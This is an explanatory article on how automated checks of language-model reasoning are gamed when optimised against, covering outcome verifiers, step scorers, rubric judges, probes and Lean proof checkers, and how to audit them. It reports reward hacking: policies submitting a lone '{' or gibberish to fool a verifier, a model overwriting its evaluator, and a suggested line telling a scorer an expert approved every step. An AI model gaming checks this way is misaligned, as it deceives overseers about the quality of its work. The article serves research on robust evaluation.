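# Gaming of automated checks on reasoning: when a score that is optimised stops tracking correctness

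## What an automated check on reasoning is, and why optimising it can spoil it

An automated check on reasoning, or more formally an audit predicate, is a written or learned rule that gives a piece of reasoning a pass, a fail or a score. The reasoning usually comes from a large language model that works through a problem in text before giving its answer. Developers use checks because a training run produces far more solutions than people could mark.

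Every automated check returns a proxy score, which stands in for a target its user cares about, such as a correct answer, sound steps, or a truthful account of why the model decided as it did. A decent proxy score mostly agrees with its target on the solutions a model ordinarily writes. The agreement can fail when someone optimises the score, because a search through thousands of solutions, or a training run that rewards high scores, also turns up solutions that score well for reasons unrelated to the target. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while performance on the target stalls or falls.

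### Kinds of check

Take a small problem. Maya buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 15 pencils away. How many does she have left? A model writes:

> 7 × 12 = 74. 74 − 15 = 69. Maya has 69 pencils left.

Both lines of working are wrong (7 × 12 is 84, and 74 − 15 is 59), but the answer is right because the two errors happen to cancel.

An outcome verifier checks only the final result. Here it extracts "69", compares it with the answer key and passes the solution. For a programming problem, it would run the program against a set of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes answer matching as simple but brittle, because a model may solve a problem correctly but write the answer in a different format from the key.

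A step scorer, or process reward model, is a learned model that scores each step separately. A good one would mark down both lines of the pencil solution, though its scores are estimates learned from labelled examples. A model that is good at telling right answers from wrong ones may still be poor at finding faulty steps, and vice versa. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) stresses that these are different properties, which need separate tests.

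A rubric judge is a language model that marks a response against a written list of criteria. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents the method as a way to break one overall verdict into criteria that the judge can assess independently. A rubric for the pencil problem might have three criteria: the solution finds the total before subtracting, the arithmetic is correct, and the answer has a unit. The solution above would get two marks out of three. If the rubric left out the arithmetic criterion, the solution would get full marks even from a judge that made no mistakes.

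A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it writes, rather than the text. It estimates something such as the chance that the answer is correct. It should pass the pencil solution if it was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, but fail it if it was trained on steps labelled sound or unsound.

A proof checker, such as the program Lean, verifies formal proofs, so someone must first translate the problem into a formal statement. Lean would reject "7 × 12 = 74" and would accept a proof that 7 × 12 − 15 = 69. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on the errors of such checks, point out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the intended problem. A translator who turned "7 boxes of 12" into 7 + 12 could obtain a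 valid proof that Maya has 4 pencils left.

### Error rates

Passing the pencil solution is correct if the target is a correct answer. But if the target is valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note.

Once the target is fixed, two numbers describe a pass-or-fail check. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Measuring either rate requires reference labels, which are more trustworthy judgments of the target from an exact program, experts or a stronger panel of judges.

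Suppose a check accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If a model gets 500 out of 1,000 problems right, the check accepts 450 correct solutions and 50 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 90%. If a weaker model gets 100 right, the same check accepts 90 correct solutions and 90 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 50%.

Real checks differ widely in the kinds of errors they make. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which used the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. For checks that return a score, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measure selection error, the probability that a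 check ranks the worse output above the better one when two outputs differ in true quality. They call a check optimistic if, on average, it scores outputs above their true quality.

### Uses of a check

A developer can use a check just to report a score, for example by running the model on a thousand problems and publishing the share of outputs that pass. Because the developer doesn't select among the outputs, the check's error rates on a similar set are a good estimate of its error rates on this one.

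A user can also use the check to select solutions. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N candidate solutions to one problem and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The model stays the same, but the selected solutions are no longer typical of what it writes.

In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes solutions, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes a group of solutions to each problem. Each solution gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two solutions out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If one of the two passes is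 a false positive, it gets the same advantage as the sound solution, which is why Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts. A detailed rubric has the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, and that the calculation does not include the goal the rubric approximates.

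Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search or a training run favours high proxy scores. Reporting a score applies none, at least until the developer starts using the published number to choose between versions of a model. A reported score has also been subject to optimisation pressure if the same judge has already served as the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* calls such an evaluation circular, even if it only reuses a judge from the same model family.

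### KL divergence

Training moves a policy away from where it started, and researchers usually measure the distance as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the initial policy produces output y, and π(y) for the probability after optimisation. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / π₀(y)],

with the sum running over all possible outputs. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on outputs that used to be rare. Imagine a policy that at first ends 10% of its solutions with the sentence "I have checked each step" and after training ends 90% of them that way, with no other change. Its KL divergence from the start is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

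Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this distance to chart how optimisation against a learned scorer first helps and then hurts. They found that reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-N did for comparable effects, so KL is a fair measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare methods. A small, well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while barely increasing KL.

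### Goodhart's law

The general worry is older than language models. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had most steadily tracked incomes, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when it is put under pressure for control purposes. In his own account, reposted in 2018 as *Goodhart's law*, he plays down the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

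The wording most people now know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the thing people aim at, which in the vocabulary used here is the proxy score.)

In the 1990s, students in Texas had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate, and its scores also counted in the evaluation of teachers and principals. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared it with the national NAEP tests, which carried no such stakes. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. So students' reading did improve, about as much as in the rest of the country, but by much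 less than their TAAS scores rose.

A smaller study by the same researchers covered about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Across individual students, TAAS mathematics scores correlated at 0.46 with scores on another mathematics test. Across school averages the correlation was only 0.02, although averaging by school normally strengthens such correlations, as it did among the tests without stakes. Scores on the state test still distinguished stronger students from weaker ones, but they did not rank schools the way other tests did, and the schools were under pressure to raise them. Klein and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they thought narrow coaching for the TAAS was a plausible one. They cautioned that the 20 schools were not a representative sample.

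### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's law does not explain why the relationship fails, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. All four can affect the same step scorer that marks solutions to problems like Maya's, say from 0 to 100.

**Regressional.** The score equals true quality plus noise, so picking high scores also picks lucky noise. The scorer may, for instance, give a few points more or less depending on trivial wording. If quality and noise are independent and both follow normal distributions, and the noise averages zero, then

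expected quality = mean + (score − mean) × V_q / (V_q + V_n),

where V_q and V_n are the variances of quality and noise. Let the average solution be worth 50, and let quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 10. A solution that scores 90, as roughly one in 400 will, then has an expected quality of 70. Halve the standard deviation of the noise and the expected quality becomes 82. No imperfect check avoids this discount. It is also fairly benign, because under these assumptions a higher score still means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues infer from this that noise of such a well-behaved kind cannot alone explain their own results, in which true quality eventually fell.

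**Extremal.** Optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the scorer learned from solutions of two to six steps, among which the ones with more written-out working were more often right. It may have learned that more steps are always better. A search for high scores then finds forty-step solutions that restate "84 is 84" and still get the subtraction wrong. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example, having seen optimised models produce very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. They expect this mechanism to account for most of the eventual decline in quality. Even a relationship that the scorer has learned correctly can change outside the observed range. If the scorer's input is cut off at some length, its marks may be accurate for every shorter solution but can't reflect how longer ones end.

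**Causal.** A feature can correlate with quality without causing it. For example, careful work might tend to produce both right answers and the closing sentence "I have checked each step", which the scorer rewards. A developer who notices this adds an instruction to the prompt that asks for the sentence. Every solution now includes it and scores go up, but a solution that gives 7 × 12 as 74 is still wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for such interventions. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include selection for a feature that does not cause quality, even when nobody intervenes.

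An **adversarial** failure occurs when another agent, whose goals differ from those of the person who set the metric, exploits the metric. Rewarding a policy for high scores can itself create this difference in goals. The policy might, for example, insert a line telling the scorer that an expert has already approved every step. In 2022 Gao and colleagues did not expect this kind of exploitation in their own experiments because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models. In a later experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a small model, Phi-4-mini, was trained in a setting where it could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended with a hacking rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of its problems.

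### Accurate on ordinary outputs, wrong on optimised ones

Apart from noise, these mechanisms can leave a check looking excellent before optimisation starts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes optimisation against a learned reward as a shift in distribution, so a reward that is accurate on its training data may still fail on what the policy later does.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to decide whether a solution's answer matches the answer key, and tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. Fine-tuning raised its true-positive rate from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. They then used it as part of the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-4o providing separate reference labels. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply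 without a matching rise in correctness as labelled by GPT-4o. The policy had learned to submit a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted. At its best, this run averaged 55.6% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone and 57.3% with the small model before fine-tuning, even though that version was less accurate at judging answers.

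The check was still unsafe. When Huang and colleagues fed it empty symbols directly, it accepted them 23.6% of the time, and they suspect their policy was too weak to discover this. But not every learned verifier fails this way. One that outputs only a verdict, without first writing out any reasoning, accepted almost none of the trick answers, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference labels throughout a training run.

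A check's error rates can change even when nobody is optimising against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without an answer key, whose false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model writing the solutions got stronger. They add that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and researchers have not yet directly measured how far these rates understate the errors a policy can exploit during reinforcement learning.

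*Odds Law* (2026) states that a pass multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by the check's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. If the check accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a pass turns even odds into nine to one. If the policy settles on a kind of wrong solution that the check accepts 90% of the time, the multiplier falls to one and a pass carries no information. The false-positive rate that matters under optimisation is therefore the highest that any way of producing wrong solutions can reach. An audit on ordinary solutions gives only a lower bound on that rate.

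## Deciding what the check should certify

The pencil solution is a false positive for one target and a correct pass for another, so a user needs to choose the target before the check. Each kind of check leaves some properties uncertified by design, and making the check more accurate doesn't change that. Optimisation can make solutions that pass without those properties more common, because they are often easier to produce than sound ones.

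### Right answers from unsound steps

Suppose a competition problem asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. The correct probability is 7/22, so the answer is 29, but a solution that wrongly arrives at 9/20 also gives 29. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this example of a numerical coincidence in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, and measure how often such cases occur after training on final answers alone.

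They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then sampled four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning can reach a right answer. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics read the solutions, decided which were unsound and sorted those by type, adding explanations where the draft list didn't fit. They set aside five problems they couldn't judge. They found 152 of 403 solutions with right answers (38%) to be unsound.

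That figure mixes serious and minor faults. The most common was a neglected precondition, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, which many teachers would forgive if x turned out to be 2. The most serious were "miracle steps", where a confused derivation suddenly produces the right expression. To find their cause, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They suspect that the model had memorised many of the answers, though they accept that the link is only correlational. If they are right, an outcome reward strengthens recall just as much as derivation.

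Larger models made the same mistakes in 2025. On 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved through unsound reasoning, annotators found faulty reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are not typical, because the problems were chosen as likely to invite such mistakes.

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a rubric score. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, and they trained a second small model to mark solutions against it. This model spotted unsound solutions better than an existing step scorer, with an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.69 against 0.38. But even among the solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound.

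On the 2024 AIME, an American competition, training on the rubric score raised the share of problems with at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%, with Gemini judging soundness. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50. But errors that happened not to affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions had become longer and more detailed.

The human labels show a smaller change. After rubric training, annotators judged the working unsound in 153 of 457 right answers (33%). The number of unsound solutions had barely changed, while the number of sound ones had grown from 251 to 304. Gemini was also stricter than the annotators, who judged 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged to be sound. It was about equally strict with both models, so its strictness doesn't explain the improvement.

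Whether a flawed derivation that reaches the right answer is acceptable depends on what the solutions are for. It may be fine for someone who needs only the final number. The flaws matter more if students will read the working, or if the policy will later be used on problems whose answers it hasn't memorised.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A step scorer usually estimates whether the solution is correct so far. In the notation of Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, the ideal score after k steps is

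r(x, y₁…yₖ) = P(y₁…yₖ is correct | x),

where x is the problem and y₁…yₖ are the steps. Nothing in this definition measures how much of the problem remains. After "7 × 12 = 84", a solution can continue with "84 = 7 × 12" and "84 is an even number", and both deserve full marks. If the user averages the step scores, padding also hides mistakes. One wrong step in four gives an average of 0.75, and sixteen true but idle additions raise it to 0.95. Under training, the same weakness can end in solutions with no content at all.

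Verifying each step exactly doesn't solve this. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method that uses Lean to check individual proof steps and turns the verdicts into rewards. Lean will accept a step that rewrites a + b as b + a, and another that changes it back. A proof counts only when no goals (statements still to be proved) remain open, which rules out endless shuffling. A step check therefore works best alongside an outcome check.

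Progress is hard to reward directly. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a reward based on the number of open goals before and after each step. In one comparison with a 7-billion-parameter prover, it did slightly worse than a plain reward for success or failure, probably because the number of goals is a poor measure of progress. Starting a proof by induction, for example, turns one goal into two but may be the right move. Another option is to estimate the chance of a correct final answer before and after each step, and reward the increase. But a jump to a memorised answer increases that chance more than almost anything else, so this method would give miracle steps a high reward.

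A learned scorer may also give high marks to steps that don't address the problem. Xu and colleagues tested scorers of up to 8 billion parameters by altering what they received. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, choosing the best of 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When the researchers deleted the problem and gave the scorer only the solutions, accuracy was still 66.1%. A much weaker policy had more to gain from selection:

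| Input to the scorer | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% |
| Problem and solution | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 32.2% |
| Solution with the wrong problem | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that these scorers reward consistency and do little to verify that a solution follows from its problem. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers, so a scorer can reconstruct much of the question from it. The scores also changed strongly when the researchers changed numbers in the problem, so the scorers were using the problem when they had it. Still, most of their ability to pick good solutions came from the solution text alone. A user should not assume that such a scorer would detect a coherent solution to a slightly easier problem, such as one that drops a condition.

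### Reasons that did not drive the answer

Sometimes the target is a truthful account of how the model reached its answer. Sound, relevant reasoning can still miss this target if it played no part in producing the answer.

*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) gave models 500 school mathematics problems, each with a confident but wrong hint. Models often derived the right answer in their working and then replaced it with the hinted one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points from 99.4%, and GPT-3.5's fell by 8.8 points. *RAudit* then used another language model to audit the working without seeing the correct answer. The auditor judges only whether the steps support the conclusion, which is enough to catch an answer that contradicts its derivation. After the auditor's criticism, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy recovered from 90.2% to 96.6%.

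An audit of this kind can't establish that the steps produced the conclusion. If a model changes its working to fit the hint, the steps and the answer agree again, and the auditor has to find the bad step without a mismatch as a clue. The result also depends on the quality of the judge. With GPT-4o as judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to tell good criticism from bad. When GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, it revealed that Claude had a strong tendency to give in.

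A more direct test is to remove the stated reasons and see whether the output changes. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examined two scores of this type for text classifiers whose "explanation" is a set of highlighted words. With "confidence" meaning the classifier's confidence in the label it predicted for the full text,

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words,

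sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the full text.

A classifier labels the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as positive with confidence 0.7. Removing the highlighted words lowers the confidence to 0.4. Comprehensiveness is the size of this drop, 0.3, and a higher value supposedly means that the highlighted words mattered more.

Hsia and colleagues raised these scores without changing the explanations. They trained a second classifier to recognise whether an input was a full text, only the highlighted words, or only what was left after deleting them. This is easy because a text reduced to a tenth of its words doesn't look like ordinary writing. The system still sent full texts to the original classifier, but it reported zero confidence in the original label for the leftovers and full confidence for the highlighted words alone. In the example,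 comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7, although a user who submits the review gets the same label and highlights.

On a set of movie reviews, one highlighting method's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89 with no change in prediction quality. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Without the trick, the best method scored 0.38.

A rival set of scores, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked text, which should remove the advantage of recognising edited inputs. Hsia and colleagues also obtained optimal scores on EVAL-X by choosing highlights that encode the label. For example, a system could highlight a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

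The researchers designed these exploits by hand and did not show that training would discover them. But deletion scores depend on how a model treats inputs that no real user sends, and a model can change that behaviour without becoming less accurate on ordinary inputs. The same applies to tests that delete steps from a language model's reasoning. Such tests are more informative about a model that has never been rewarded for passing them.

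### A correct proof of a different statement

A proof checker rules out unsound steps, but the formal statement can still be wrong, as in the valid proof that Maya has 4 pencils left. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural translation into Lean covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The translation compiles as a statement, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

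That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the resulting statement. Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *Sage* (2026) notes that a draft translation can make the original claim trivial and still pass Lean's type check, and contradictory hypotheses make any conclusion provable.

A reader can't always catch such errors by inspecting a few lines. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that they are right, because a badly defined group would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable. This argument fails if a system can adjust the definitions until some proof goes through.

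The formal theorem can also be narrower than the claim people attach to it. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said the code did. In one case, the paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only one of its corollaries. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December is a milder case. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. The papers also assert that infinitely many exist.

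Optimisation makes the statement gap worse when the system writes its own statements. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language-model judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. They then let the model use Lean's error messages to repair its drafts:

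| | Compiled | Faithful | Compiled but not faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |

The feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also produced many more statements that compiled but meant something different from the original. When Zhang and colleagues added two further tools, human reviewers examined all 67 compiling translations that the judges had rejected and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

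In one disputed case, a small difference between a textbook statement and its formal translation made the translation false. The textbook says that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library assigns the inverse 0 to any matrix that has none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every formal condition but does not contain the identity. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

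*FormaRL* (2025) rewards a translator only when its statement passes Lean's syntax check and a language model finds the statement consistent with the original problem. Without the consistency test, the translator quickly learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement every time. It copied the problem's English wording into its output when the syntax check was removed instead.

Newer models make fewer of these errors on textbook material. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review found translation errors in only 4 of them. Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of that review, so it was partly reviewing its own translations. Errors were more common when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, was tested on harder mathematics. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked it for both a formal statement and a proof of 178 theorems at postgraduate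 to research level. Lean accepted 61.8% of the outputs, but only 11.2% matched the intended theorem.

Han and colleagues check whether a generated statement matches the intended theorem by using a set of consequences that together are equivalent to that theorem. Lean tests whether the generated statement implies each consequence, which catches missing conclusions. It also tests whether the consequences jointly imply the generated statement, which catches additions. The verdicts agreed with experts' 98.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for compilation alone. The researchers keep the tests hidden so that developers can't optimise against them. Since the method needs a trusted formal version of each theorem, it suits benchmarks better than new questions.

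For a new question, it is safest to fix the statement before the search for a proof begins. Comparator, a tool listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, takes the statement from one file, the proposed proof from another, and a list of permitted axioms, so the policy can't weaken the theorem or assume it as an extra axiom. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions. Earlier tests of faithfulness did not cover definitions, according to *MathAtlas* (2026). Automated help works better if it identifies the phrase that was formalized incorrectly. Most existing methods assess only the statement as a whole, so *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 4,982 annotated links between informal phrases and their formal counterparts.

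### Matching the check to the target

The table assumes that each check works as intended, so its third column lists what remains open even without measurement errors.

| Kind of check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | The answer matches the key, or the program passes its tests | Whether the working is sound | Only the result matters, and the policy is unlikely to guess or recall it |
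| Step scorer | Each step is probably correct | Whether the steps make progress | The user needs to locate errors and can also check the outcome |
| Rubric judge | The response meets the written criteria | Anything the criteria omit | Soundness matters, and someone can write criteria for each problem |
| Probe | The activations resemble those of examples with the chosen label | Any property the labels did not cover | The user has access to the model's internals and reliable labels for the target |
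| Blind audit of the working | The steps support the conclusion | Whether the premises are true, and whether the steps produced the answer | No answer key exists |
| Deletion test | The output changes when the stated reasons are missing | Whether the model treats edited inputs like ordinary ones | The user wants to study a model that has not trained against the test |
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether that statement matches the question | A trusted person can fix the statement and definitions in advance |

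## Measuring the check's errors before optimising against it

A check designed to measure the right thing still makes mistakes, and its accuracy on ordinary outputs doesn't show which of those mistakes a search or training run will find. An audit therefore has to include unusual outputs. Before anyone trains a policy, the auditor can write outputs of known quality, compare the check's ranking of them with the true ranking, and then separately examine the outputs the check scores highest.

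### Outputs of known quality

If the target is sound working, an audit might use these answers to the pencil problem:

| Type | Output | What it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 69. Maya has 69 pencils left. | Full marks |
| Padded | The sound solution, plus "84 is an even number. 84 = 7 × 12." | No more than the sound solution |
| Partial | 84 − 15 = 69. Maya has 69 pencils left. | Some marks |
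| Bare | 69 | Few or none |
| Wrong | 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 71. Maya has 71 pencils left. | Less than the sound solution |
| Empty | "Thought process:" | None |

If the check scores the padded answer above the sound one, it is rewarding length. It is not assessing the reasoning if it gives full marks to the answer with no working. For a step scorer, the auditor can also introduce an error into a single step and see whether that step's score falls.

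Software can produce such outputs in bulk. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that uses a language model to rewrite real responses. Some rewrites reverse the correct verdict. Others change only the layout, wording or length, so the score should stay the same. The tool can also generate a response for each level of a grading scale. A second model checks that a rewrite has the intended quality, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. Reviewers accepted the short rewritten texts without changes, but they had to edit 14 of 16 long transcripts of AI agents in which the tool was supposed to insert violations.

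An audit also needs correct outputs in every format it tests. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran deliberately flawed outputs through several open-source validators. One of them, which checks structured tool calls, accepted none of 80 bad calls, but only because it failed to parse any of them. The test set contained no correct calls, so the error rates did not reveal this failure. A mathematics checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether these are errors depends on the rule the user wants to enforce. A stricter checker accepted none of the ten, but it could parse only 76% of the test cases, compared with 90% for math-verify.

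### Selection error and the average gap

Two numbers summarise how the check handles these outputs. Selection error, in full, is

selection error = P(the worse output scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores tie),

over pairs of outputs that differ in true quality. It makes sense to pair outputs to the same problem, since best-of-N and GRPO only ever compare those. The other number is the signed gap, the average of the score minus the true quality. A positive gap makes the check optimistic and a negative one makes it pessimistic.

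If outputs are either right or wrong, selection error is one minus the AUROC. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. But published AUROCs often pool outputs from different problems, and a check can do well on a pooled set just by giving higher scores to outputs on easy problems.

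Accuracy can hide large differences in selection error. Suppose two checks mark the same ten solutions out of 100, with a pass mark of 50:

| | Scores of five correct solutions | Scores of five wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | 90, 85, 80, 75, 70 | 55, 40, 30, 20, 10 |
| Check B | 90, 85, 80, 75, 70 | 95, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

Each check passes one wrong solution and gets the other nine verdicts right, so both are 90% accurate. The five correct and five wrong solutions form 25 correct-wrong pairs. Check A scores the correct solution higher in every pair, so its selection error is zero. Check B scores one wrong solution above all five correct ones, so it misranks 5 of the 25 pairs and its selection error is 0.20. A user who keeps the highest-scoring solution gets a correct one with check A and a wrong one with check B.

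If a correct solution is worth 100 and a wrong one 0, the signed gap is +5.5 for A and +9.5 for B. If A's scores were all 20 points lower, its gap would be −14.5, but its selection error would still be zero. The change wouldn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, or GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean.

Scoring a bad output too high is usually a riskier mistake for a check than scoring a good output too low, because optimisation can then produce more outputs like the bad one. Scoring a good output too low wastes some of the training signal, but the policy can often write a different good output instead. In the experiments by Dev and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of 32 edited agent transcripts correctly. Opus missed 5 of 16 violations and wrongly faulted 1 clean transcript, while Gemini missed 2 violations and wrongly faulted 4 clean transcripts.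 The samples are tiny, but if the pattern held, Opus would be riskier to use as a reward.

Both numbers also depend on the mix of outputs in the audit set. A check that rewards padding looks worse on a set full of padded answers than on one with only a few, so it helps to report results for each type of output as well as the total.

### The highest-scored outputs

Averages over the whole score range give little weight to the part that optimisation uses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a policy trained to maximise the score with a penalty, of strength β, on its KL divergence from the start. The ideal solution multiplies the initial probability of each output by e^(score/β), up to a constant. Suppose the initial scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The share of the trained policy's outputs that come from what used to be the top tenth of scores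 is

(e¹⁰ − e⁹) / (e¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 63%,

at a KL divergence of only about 1.3 nats. A check that misjudges the top tenth therefore misjudges most of what the policy now writes. In their calculations, a score that ranks the best 10% of outputs correctly and misgrades the rest still leads to nearly optimal results under moderate optimisation.

Biometric systems have a similar problem, since they must almost never accept an impostor. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) reports on a speaker-recognition system with an AUROC of 0.975. At a threshold that let through one impostor in a thousand, it recognised only 45.3% of genuine speakers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example from language models, in which a learned scorer placed a long, step-by-step but wrong solution at the 99.8th percentile. A random sample of a hundred outputs would probably contain nothing scored that high.

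To examine this region, an auditor can take 60 problems, sample as many solutions to each as the user intends to search through, and obtain a reference label for the highest-scoring one. Suppose all 60 turn out to be correct. If 5% of such top-scored solutions were really wrong, the chance of seeing no errors would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so a clean result would be unusual but hardly impossible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact upper limit after zero events in n cases as 1 − α^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. For 60 cases and 95% confidence,

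1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

A quick approximation is 3/n. To get the limit below 1%, the auditor needs 299 clean cases, and for 0.1% about 3,000.

Strictly, this gives an upper bound on the share of top-scored solutions that are wrong. The same formula bounds the false-positive rate if the 60 cases are wrong solutions and the check rejects them all. Both uses assume independent cases, so 20 solutions to each of three problems would be much weaker evidence than one solution to each of 60 problems. The bound also applies only to the policy that wrote the solutions, and training changes that policy.

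### Seven flawed checks and an exact reference

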